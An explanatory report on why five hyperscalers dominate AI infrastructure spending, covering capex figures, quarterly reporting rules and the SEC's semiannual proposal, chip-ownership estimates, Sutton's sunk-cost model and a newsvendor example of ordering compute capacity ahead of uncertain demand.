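# Why a few firms do most AI infrastructure spending, and how quarterly reporting and planning horizons affect it

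## What is being bought, and how a quarterly report works

AI infrastructure is the equipment that runs artificial intelligence models: specialized chips, the servers that hold them, and the data centers that house, power and cool the servers. Five American companies own most of the world's supply: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers, a term for companies that own and run very large data centers worldwide. Together they are committing hundreds of billions of dollars a year to more infrastructure. Because their shares trade on American stock exchanges, American rules require them to publish financial results every quarter.

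People who write about AI infrastructure spending tend to combine three claims: that a few companies do most of it, that they are spending too much, and that quarterly reporting is the cause. The first can be checked by adding up what each company spends, but it doesn't establish the second, because a small group can invest well or badly. Even if the companies are spending too much, quarterly reporting may have nothing to do with it, since rivalry or optimism could lead them to overspend even if they reported far less often.

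### Inside an AI data center

A data center is a building full of computers, and AI data centers differ from others in the kind of chip those computers use. Training or running a model means repeating a few kinds of arithmetic an enormous number of times. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do thousands of these calculations at once. The American company Nvidia is the leading GPU designer, and Google designs its own equivalent, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Factories, mostly in Asia, make the chips, and server makers such as Dell build them into racks, which are cabinets of computers that arrive largely assembled.

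*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), estimates what it costs to put one Nvidia rack into operation in the United States. The rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors, takes up less than a square meter and costs about $3 million. Everything around it adds another $1.5 million: roughly $530,000 for electrical systems, $380,000 for cooling, $240,000 for the building, $120,000 for land and the rest for miscellaneous items. The smaller figures are rough because the economists averaged estimates from several industry sources and then adjusted them for liquid-cooled equipment. The total also leaves out power plants because the economists assumed the owner buys electricity.

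Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, estimates in its *AI Chip Owners* database that an AI data center draws about twice as much power as its chips alone. The other half goes to the other parts of the servers, the cooling, and the network of cables and switches that lets thousands of chips work on one job.

Alphabet plans a similar split for 2026, with about 60% of its capital spending going to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment (S&P Global, 2026).

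### Who pays for it

The company that owns the equipment is often not the one that uses it. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers use their chips in three broad ways. They rent the chips out over the internet, which is the cloud business; supply their own AI laboratories; and run AI inside existing products, such as Google Search or the systems that pick which posts and advertisements Meta's users see. Epoch AI could not determine which use takes the most chips.

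The mix differs by company. Oracle mainly rents its chips out. Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI, and uses the chips it owns, but it also rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is the largest of the neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Microsoft also rents capacity from neoclouds and rents some of it to its own customers. Alphabet builds most of its data centers and leases the others, its finance chief said in March 2026.

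Some AI developers own very little of the computing equipment they use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rents nearly all its computing power, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rents chiefly from Amazon and Google, though it planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. When OpenAI rents a rack from Oracle, Oracle records the purchase of the rack and OpenAI records only the rent. A ranking of companies by equipment spending therefore lists the owners of the equipment, even when the demand comes from a tenant.

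### One machine in the accounts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last more than a year, such as servers and buildings. The company spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life, the number of years the company assumes the asset will earn money. The share of the cost charged against profit each year is depreciation. Profit is revenue minus running costs and depreciation (and interest and tax, which the example below ignores). Free cash flow is cash from running the business minus capex, with the whole purchase counted in the period when the company pays for it.

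Suppose a company pays $4.5 million for the rack and its surroundings on the first day of a quarter. It rents the rack out without a break at $6.6 million a year, the price CoreWeave was quoting in October 2025. Running costs come to $190,000 a year, the figure that Carpinelli and colleagues estimate, more than half of it for electricity. The company assumes a useful life of five years for the lot. (Real accounts would separate the parts. Land does not depreciate at all, and a building outlasts a server.)

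| $ million | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rent received | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Running costs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Depreciation | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| **Profit** | **1.38** | **1.38** |
| Capital expenditure | 4.50 | 0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−2.89** | **1.61** |

In its first quarter, the same rack produces a profit of $1.38 million and a cash outflow of $2.89 million. Both figures are correct. Profit and cash flow differ only in timing and add up to the same total over the full five years. The profit figure assumes the rack lasts five years, and a shorter assumed life would lower it without changing the cash outflow.

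A company that keeps buying more racks each quarter can report good profits and poor free cash flow for a long time. At Alphabet, for example, capex more than doubled from a year earlier to $44.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and free cash flow fell by 74%, according to S&P Global.

The example is useful for learning the terms, but it is a poor guide to what a hyperscaler earns. The rack earns back its cost within three quarters, which is suspiciously fast. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate a payback period of around a year, with a considerable margin of error, and their estimate also uses list prices, although large customers negotiate discounts. Chips fail or sit idle, the owner has to pay for staff and for the software that manages the rentals, and rents may drop when a better chip comes out.

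### The earnings cycle

*Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a proposal from the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the present rules and argues for looser ones. The law requires only some of what investors think of as quarterly reporting, and companies do the rest out of habit.

Before a quarter ends, analysts at banks and research firms publish forecasts of a company's revenue, profit and capex, and data firms average these into a "consensus". A few weeks after the quarter ends, the company publishes an earnings release with the main figures. It must furnish the release to the SEC on Form 8-K, the form for prompt notice of important events, but the rules do not require an outside accountant to review the numbers first.

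The earnings call usually follows the release within hours. Managers don't have to file what they say on the call if they announce it in advance, hold it within 48 hours of the release and let the public listen. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) is typical. It began at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, half an hour after the New York exchanges closed. The executives gave their presentations while everyone else listened in silence, then took questions.

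Around the same time, many companies give guidance, a public forecast of their own coming results or spending. In July 2026 Alphabet raised its capex guidance for the year from between $180 billion and $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Analysts' consensus beforehand was $187.8 billion, S&P Global reports. The midpoint of the new range was about $12 billion higher, and that unexpected increase mattered more to investors that day than the $200 billion total.

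Share prices respond to surprises of this kind, usually within minutes, but it is often hard to tell which surprise moved them. The Star's *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) describes an example from October 2025. Alphabet announced quarterly revenue of $102.35 billion, against an average forecast of $99.89 billion. It also raised its capex guidance for the second time that year, to between $91 billion and $93 billion. The shares rose 6% in after-hours trading. The rise alone does not show whether investors liked the extra spending or liked the revenue enough to accept it.

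The full quarterly report, Form 10-Q, is due within 40 days of the end of the quarter for large companies and 45 for small ones. It contains complete financial statements, management's discussion of the results, changes in the main risks, legal proceedings, and certifications from the chief executive and chief financial officer. An independent accountant reviews the financial statements, which is a much lighter check than an audit. Companies file three 10-Qs a year, and the audited annual report covers the fourth quarter.

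Large American companies pay their top executives mostly in shares or in awards that depend on the share price, so those executives lose money if the price falls after one quarter's results. The SEC acknowledges that pay design and the guidance managers choose to give may do more to shorten managers' horizons than the reporting calendar does. Investors seem to agree. In a survey published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in July 2026, 85% of respondents called incentives and pay significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in how often companies report.

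The 10-Q is the only compulsory part of the quarterly routine. Federal securities law imposes no general duty to publish an earnings release, hold a call or give guidance. The SEC has required quarterly reports since 1970, and it required half-yearly ones for the 15 years before that. Its May 2026 proposal would let each company choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports, and would not change the voluntary practices. The proposal followed a September 2025 recommendation from President Trump, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). The change was still a proposal in late November 2026, and four Wharton professors were arguing in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that the SEC had overstated the benefits of half-yearly reporting and understated the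 harms.

### The puzzle

Critics of quarterly reporting usually say it makes companies invest too little. A new factory or research program costs money now and brings returns years later, so a manager who is about to report results has a reason to delay it. Economists use the term short-termism for giving up long-run value to improve near-term results. According to CCMR (2026), a comment letter from the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, the SEC justifies its proposed change partly by arguing that compulsory quarterly reports draw managers' attention away from capital expenditure and research. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that campaigns for longer horizons in business, supports the proposal as a step against short-termism.

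Some evidence supports the complaint. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) found a large fall in investment among American companies that moved to more frequent reports between 1950 and 1970. In a 2005 survey of 400 executives, cited by the SEC, 78% said they would give up some long-term value to make earnings look smoother.

Yet companies that report every quarter are now making some of the largest long-term investments on record. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion on capex in 2024 and was planning to spend about four times as much in 2026, with a further increase in 2027. It kept publicly raising its planned spending above analysts' forecasts while its free cash flow shrank.

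A company can spend $200 billion and still spend less than it would have without quarterly results, so the size of the total does not refute the complaint. It is also unclear how long-term the investment is. The SEC expects reporting frequency to matter less for projects meant to pay off in five or ten years. A data center only partly fits that description, because the building may serve for decades but most of the money goes on servers, which age much faster.

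There are three main possible explanations for why companies that report quarterly still make such large, slow investments. The pressure to report good quarters may be weak at these particular companies. It may be real, but managers may fear falling behind a rival more than they fear a bad quarter. Or the pressure may itself encourage this kind of spending, because investors can see a data center and count it. The effect of the SEC's proposal depends on which explanation is right. Half-yearly reports would change little if the pressure is weak. They would remove a restraint on spending if competition is outweighing the pressure, and they might slow construction if quarterly pressure has been helping to drive it.

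## Company filings and chip counts: who spends, and why so few

All five hyperscalers publish their capex. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) took the figures for 2022 to 2025 from annual reports and added forecasts for 2026, most of them the companies' own. The last column below gives the companies' guidance at the end of October 2026, taken from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), a quarterly tally of spending by the largest technology companies.

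| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| **Total** | **155** | **150** | **226** | **381** | **755** | **720–740 (without Oracle)** |

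The five companies spent about as much in 2023 as in 2022. Their spending then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and was forecast in June to almost double in 2026. If Oracle still spends the $65 billion in that forecast, the October figures imply a 2026 total of roughly $800 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, the four larger companies spent over $210 billion, more than all five spent in 2023.

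Guidance for 2026 mostly rose during the year. In January the four larger companies' plans came to about $640 billion. Microsoft made the only cut in October, from $175 billion to $170 billion. It blamed other companies' late deliveries of computing capacity, so the cut doesn't suggest that Microsoft expects less demand. Wachter and Wachter estimate the five-company total for 2027 at about $1.09 trillion, based on contracts and leases that the companies had disclosed. No company had issued formal guidance for 2027 when they wrote. In October, Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect a large increase.

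### Why published totals disagree

Published figures for Amazon's 2025 capex differ. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, gives $128 billion, and Wachter and Wachter give $132 billion. The figures probably differ because Amazon often quotes its purchases after subtracting incentives and proceeds from equipment sales. For the third quarter of 2026, 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, gives $75.9 billion and Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion. Fitzgerald's figure includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases.

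The gap between capex and cash paid is wider at Microsoft. Its capex for the same quarter was $45.2 billion (Bishop, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, 2026), but it paid only $39.4 billion in cash (格隆汇, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, 2026). The larger figure includes finance leases and equipment Microsoft had received but not yet paid for.

Accounting years distort the table more than leases do. Microsoft's year ends in June, so its $65 billion for 2025 covers July 2024 to June 2025, while its October guidance covers the calendar year 2026. The two columns are therefore eighteen months apart instead of the one year their labels suggest, at a time of very fast growth. The $45.2 billion was a 30% increase on the year before, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), so Microsoft spent about $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025, none of which appears under 2025 in the table. Oracle's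 year ends in May. Its row also leaves out chips that customers supply or pay for in advance, so it understates how much equipment Oracle's data centers hold.

The table also includes much spending unrelated to AI. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 includes robots and satellites. Amazon's capex has also always included warehouses. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter, about 65%, and AWS runs a good deal of non-AI computing too. Wachter and Wachter use the whole $155 billion of 2022 as their starting point for AI investment, but acknowledge that it covers offices, logistics and older cloud services. The growth since 2022 is a better guide to AI spending than the totals.

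No plausible correction would bring another Western company close to the four largest. Wachter and Wachter also added up capex at four neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) and at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which owns its data centers and has since become part of SpaceX. These five companies spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025. None of this spending is already counted in the table, because the rent hyperscalers pay to neoclouds isn't capex. The hyperscalers accounted for 91% of the combined $419 billion in 2025, down from 93% in 2024. Both percentages are somewhat too high, because the hyperscalers' spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the combined total omits Chinese companies, governments and other buyers of AI chips.

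### Counting chips instead of dollars

Epoch AI avoids the warehouse problem by counting chips. It estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue to estimate how many chips of each kind they delivered, then assigns them to owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. To add different chips together, it converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that suits AI, by the speed of Nvidia's H100 GPU. For example, Google's seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the middle result, usually with a range around it.

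Epoch AI acknowledges several limitations in its data. Chip makers often record a sale when they deliver to a server maker, which can be weeks or months before the finished machine is running. The count omits chips smuggled into China, and including them would lower the hyperscalers' share. A significant minority of chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI groups as "Other". Its estimates of how Nvidia divided its output among customers are also uncertain for most hyperscalers before 2024, and for Oracle before 2025. The rise from 63% to 71% depends on that early period, so the 71% figure is more reliable than the trend.

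The hyperscalers' 71% share mostly reflects recent buying. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about two-thirds of what existed at the end of the year was less than a year old. If the hyperscalers' share a year earlier was between 63% and 71%, they must have bought between 71% and 75% of the computing power that chip makers sold during 2025.

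The neoclouds and xAI gained a little share of spending that year, while the hyperscalers gained share of chips over the two years. Both can be true because Epoch AI's total also covers Chinese companies and many smaller buyers, which presumably lost share to everyone else.

Amazon spends the most, but Google owns the most AI computing power, about a quarter of the world total. Meta owns roughly a tenth, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together own a little over a third.

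### Owners and users

Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who develops AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | In use, million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
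| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI was probably the largest user, but its range overlaps so much with Google DeepMind's that Google DeepMind could easily have used more.

The five developers together used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million were running worldwide, assuming chips take about three months to go from sale to operation. Well over half of the world's AI computing power was therefore used for other work, such as choosing posts and advertisements, running less prominent language models, or working on images, biology and robotics. The hyperscalers are spending on more than a few famous laboratories, though those laboratories are growing faster than the rest. OpenAI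 planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Testing the explanations

The obvious reason so few companies build on this scale is money. The hyperscalers had large, profitable businesses before the AI boom, and those businesses still produce a lot of cash. Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of operating cash flow (cash from running the business, before capex) for the year to September 2026. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* release puts its operating profit for a single quarter at $45.9 billion, and Alphabet's was $40.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta's operations brought in about $33 billion of cash that quarter, based on figures in Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The four neoclouds and xAI together spent only a little more on capex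 in all of 2025 than Meta's operations brought in that quarter.

Existing cash better explains which firms could start building than which can continue. Amazon's free cash flow for the year to September was minus $42.4 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow. Meta also spent more than it took in. Among the four largest spenders, only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow. Cash also doesn't predict very well which firms join the spending. Oracle spent just $7 billion in 2024, and in February 2026 it needed a $50 billion financing program to pay for the following year's construction. Apple produces cash on a similar scale to the biggest spenders but isn't among them.

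A company whose capital spending exceeds its cash must borrow or sell stock, which may be easier for large companies. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter of 2026, Rijo reports. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment. These examples show that large companies can raise money, but this explanation also depends on their raising it cheaply, which the examples don't show. A fair test would compare the interest rates that Alphabet and CoreWeave pay on similar debts. A lower rate for Alphabet wouldn't be surprising, because it could repay lenders from search advertising revenue if AI disappointed, and CoreWeave has no such fallback.

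Big buyers may also get chips and power first. They can commit to larger purchases, which gives a supplier deciding whether to expand a factory good reason to prefer them. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Some of these run past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun more than doubled in nine months, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026.

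It is harder to establish whether suppliers favor the hyperscalers. Epoch AI has to estimate how Nvidia's chips are divided among customers, so outsiders can hardly tell who had to wait. Size clearly doesn't protect a company from shortages. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that customers still wanted more than the company could supply, 格隆汇 reports. Any priority suppliers give big customers also didn't stop xAI, a well-funded company that started only in 2023, from getting enough chips and electricity for about 550,000 H100-equivalents at two sites in Memphis by the end of 2025.

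Google spends less than Amazon but owns more AI computing power. One likely reason is that it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its in-house chips, called TPUs. Amazon also has its own AI chip, Trainium. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s at Project Rainier, a campus in Indiana. Customers' spending commitments for Amazon's in-house chips grew more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍, although that figure includes Graviton, an ordinary processor.

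But Epoch AI's count of the world's leading AI chips doesn't include any designed by Microsoft, Meta or Oracle, so in-house chips can't explain why those three are on the list. Firms that do design their own chips may not keep that advantage to themselves. Alphabet has agreed to supply TPUs to outside buyers, with most of the revenue due in 2027, and Amazon intends to offer Trainium outside its own cloud from the end of 2027.

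Economies of scale are easiest to see at a single site, where thousands of chips can share one network, power connection, cooling system and staff. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has projects of this kind in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion in total. Meta owns 20% of them and has committed to invest that share of the cost, about $8 billion. It will rent the finished facilities, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana.

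The planned spending on Stargate is much larger. OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Oracle announced it in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI in the United States. That is more than all five hyperscalers together spent in 2025, but it was a statement of intent, whereas the capex in annual reports is money already spent. Epoch AI counts Stargate among the capacity that Oracle provides to OpenAI.

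A large site doesn't require a large company, however. $800 billion a year would pay for around forty sites like Meta's, at about $20 billion each. The $41 billion may cover the buildings without the chips. If so, the full cost would be about three times as high, judging by the split that Carpinelli and colleagues found for a single rack, and $800 billion would still pay for thirteen sites. Economies of scale within a site therefore leave room for a dozen owners or more. For scale to explain why there are only five, running many sites at once would have to save a lot of money. Those savings could plausibly come from chip design and data center software, which a company pays for once and uses everywhere.

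Finally, the hyperscalers already have demand for more chips. AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders, according to 鲍. Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come, though that includes office software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that companies want to run AI where they already keep their data and applications, which favors the established clouds. Meta has no cloud customers, but its advertising business can use many chips. Building is also less risky for hyperscalers because they can use spare chips in their own products, while a neocloud has to find another tenant.

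Ready customers best explain Oracle's spending, because it had far less cash than the others and no AI chip of its own, but did have OpenAI as a customer. The explanation has limits. Some demand comes from circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer, as Amazon has done with Anthropic and Microsoft with OpenAI. AI laboratories also shop around more than ordinary businesses do. OpenAI started with Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, so a newcomer with working chips has a fair chance of winning its business.

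### Sutton's argument about fixed outlays

Advantages like these need not matter less as the market grows, even though a bigger market has room for more firms. The economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Suppose every firm has to pay the same fixed cost, F, to enter a market. Customers spend a total of S, and N identical firms compete by choosing how much to produce. In a simple version of Sutton's model, each firm earns S/N² before paying its fixed cost. Doubling the number of firms cuts each one's profit to a quarter, because they share the sales and also drive down the price. New firms keep entering until the profit only just covers F, which gives

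N = √(S/F).

If the fixed cost is $10 billion, there is room for five firms when customers spend $250 billion and ten when they spend $1 trillion.

Now suppose firms can choose how much to spend. A firm with a higher fixed outlay gets a better product, and customers will pay more for it. Let β be the percentage by which a firm must raise its outlay to improve quality by 1%. Each firm goes on spending until another dollar of outlay would bring in only a dollar of extra profit, and new firms enter until profit only just covers the outlay. Together these two conditions give

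(N − 1)²/N = β/2.

Market size cancels out of the equation. If β is 6.4, there is room for five firms whether customers spend $250 billion or $1 trillion, but each firm's outlay grows from $10 billion to $40 billion. A larger market makes it worth spending more to beat rivals on quality, and a newcomer would have to match the higher outlay. This value of β is only illustrative, and nobody has measured it for AI. Sutton's general result is weaker than the example. When firms compete in this way, concentration can't fall below a certain floor however large the market becomes, but that floor may be high or low.

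The capex table only partly matches what Sutton describes. Spending is about five times as high in 2026 as in 2022, and the same companies are still doing it, but his argument applies only to outlays that improve the product for all customers at once. Training a model fits because the developer pays for it once and every user gets the better model, whereas renting out racks doesn't fit because twice as many customers need about twice as many racks. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between developing models and serving users, according to Epoch AI, so only about half of it resembles Sutton's fixed outlay.

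The outlay also has to be sunk, meaning that the firm can't get the money back if it gives up. Spending on AI chips is less sunk than it looks, because a company can recover money by leasing them to a rival. According to Epoch AI, xAI used Colossus 1, one of its Memphis data centers, for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site and part of a second one to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Sutton's argument thus applies better to the developers of leading models than to the owners of data centers. Google and Meta are both, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which fit the argument best, don't appear in the capex table.

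### Capacity outside the five

Owners other than the hyperscalers, including Chinese companies, neoclouds, xAI and the large "Other" group, held about 29% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Capex at the four neoclouds and xAI more than doubled that year, while the hyperscalers' rose by 69%. SpaceX owned no AI data centers three years ago, but it now owns xAI's and rents capacity to Google, a hyperscaler, as well as to Anthropic.

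Neoclouds compete with the hyperscalers but also rent computing capacity to Microsoft and Meta, so a neocloud's growth can be part of a hyperscaler's expansion.

Open-weight models have a similarly mixed effect. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a business can run one on its own machines or on the cheapest ones it can rent. This makes it easier to do without OpenAI or Anthropic, and Epoch AI thinks demand for open-weight models may be surging. But the models still need chips, which the hyperscalers are willing to provide. Amazon offers its cloud customers Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies, alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

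The five companies' share of capex could fall without weakening their control of computing. Outside investors will own most of Meta's Louisiana and Texas sites, but Meta will occupy them. If other hyperscalers adopt the same arrangement, less of the construction will appear in their capex even though they use just as much of the capacity.

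## How far ahead computing capacity must be ordered

Meta has committed to help pay for data centers in Texas and Louisiana that it can't start renting until 2028 and 2029. Such waits are normal because some data center parts take years to arrive. Buyers have to choose how much capacity to order well before they know how much they can use or sell.

### Electricity, buildings and chips

Electricity can take the longest to secure. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the wait for new gas turbines, which drive gas-fired power stations, at five to seven years. A turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would therefore arrive between late 2031 and late 2033. Solar and wind farms are quicker to build, though permits and local opposition can delay them for years. New power plants and data centers must also wait for a grid connection, for a time that varies widely by location.

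High prices have not brought much new supply so far. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power plants commit to be available in a future year. Its demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, mostly because of data centers. The July 2026 auction drew only about half a gigawatt of new supply. Crosier and colleagues suggest that investors hold back because forecasts of data center demand may be wrong and because each new plant lowers the price that the investor's other plants earn.

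Data centers can be ready sooner than newly ordered gas turbines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that building or reserving a data center takes a year or two. That is presumably true only if power is available. Amodei also guessed that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that the figure would roughly triple each year, to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. Gas turbines ordered now would arrive too late to support that growth, so it would need plants already on order or a quicker source of power.

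Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts work about three months after its maker sells it. The wait before the sale can be much longer. Anthropic has agreed to buy TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Memory is scarce too. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix said in October 2026 that it had sold all its output until 2029 and that demand was twice supply, according to *微软电话会* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

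These waits overlap, so the slowest part determines when the capacity is ready. A company can have a signed contract, a finished building and a full set of chips and still be unable to switch the chips on. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that a company has contracted from capacity that has power and permits.

AI developers can't predict demand nearly as far ahead as they must order computing capacity. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate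 of $17.0 billion a quarter.

Cloud companies appear able to forecast demand further ahead because they have hundreds of billions of dollars in unfilled orders, but much of that backlog comes from AI developers. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon alone equals about a fifth of AWS's backlog, so Amazon's forecast depends partly on Anthropic's customers, who can leave next month.

### What a buyer can cancel

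Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filing describes these contracts in unusual detail. The table uses Zinner's account of the filing.

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Google | At least 114.5 | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
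| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | To May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | Into 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Google and others, for TPU capacity | 125–150 (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Payments depend on delivery, deployment and price |

Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceXAI contracts are much easier to leave, but SpaceXAI can also end them, so Anthropic is less certain of keeping that capacity.

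Adding up the table would mix firm debts with amounts that may never fall due. Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations totaling $900.9 billion in November 2026, with some running to 2045, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The total was $895.4 billion in an amendment filed eight days earlier. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that about a quarter of that, $213.8 billion, could still lapse because someone had a right to terminate or a supplier had yet to secure money, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda ends if Lambda can't lease a facility. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due within a year.

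A company that can't cancel an order for computing capacity may be able to rent the capacity out, as SpaceXAI does to Anthropic. The rent will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, two and a half times the rate that Epoch AI gave for the original agreement. Renting out capacity works while other companies are short of chips, but if demand for AI fell everywhere, all the owners would be looking for tenants at the same time.

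Power contracts are harder to match to demand than chip contracts because they last longer. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years, about four times as long as its chip leases, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). To use the power for the full term, Anthropic would need enough work for about four successive sets of chips.

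### Choosing capacity before demand is known

Suppose a company has to order computing capacity now for a date two years away. Demand will then be 2, 4 or 8 gigawatts, each equally likely. Each idle gigawatt costs the company 10, and each gigawatt of demand it can't serve costs 15 in lost profit. The units could be billions of dollars a year, since Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

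Let *p* be the chance that the capacity already ordered will be enough. One more gigawatt then has a chance *p* of standing idle, at a cost of 10, and a chance 1 − *p* of preventing a loss of 15. It is worth ordering as long as 15(1 − *p*) is greater than 10*p*, which means as long as *p* is below 15 ÷ (15 + 10), or 0.6. The general rule is to build until the chance that demand is met reaches

missing cost ÷ (missing cost + idle cost).

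Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Here, 2 gigawatts would meet demand with probability one-third, and 4 gigawatts with probability two-thirds. The company orders 4 gigawatts because that is the smallest order with at least a 0.6 probability of meeting demand.

Now suppose that customers who can't get capacity switch permanently to a rival, so a missing gigawatt costs 40. The rule then gives 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Four gigawatts no longer reaches that level, so the company orders eight.

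| Capacity ordered | Average cost if a missing gigawatt costs 15 | Average cost if a missing gigawatt costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 gigawatts | 40.0 | 106.7 |
| 4 gigawatts | **26.7** | 60.0 |
| 8 gigawatts | 33.3 | **33.3** |

The demand forecast is the same in both columns. The order doubles only because the company has raised its estimate of the cost of being short of capacity, and it switches to the larger order when that estimate passes 20.

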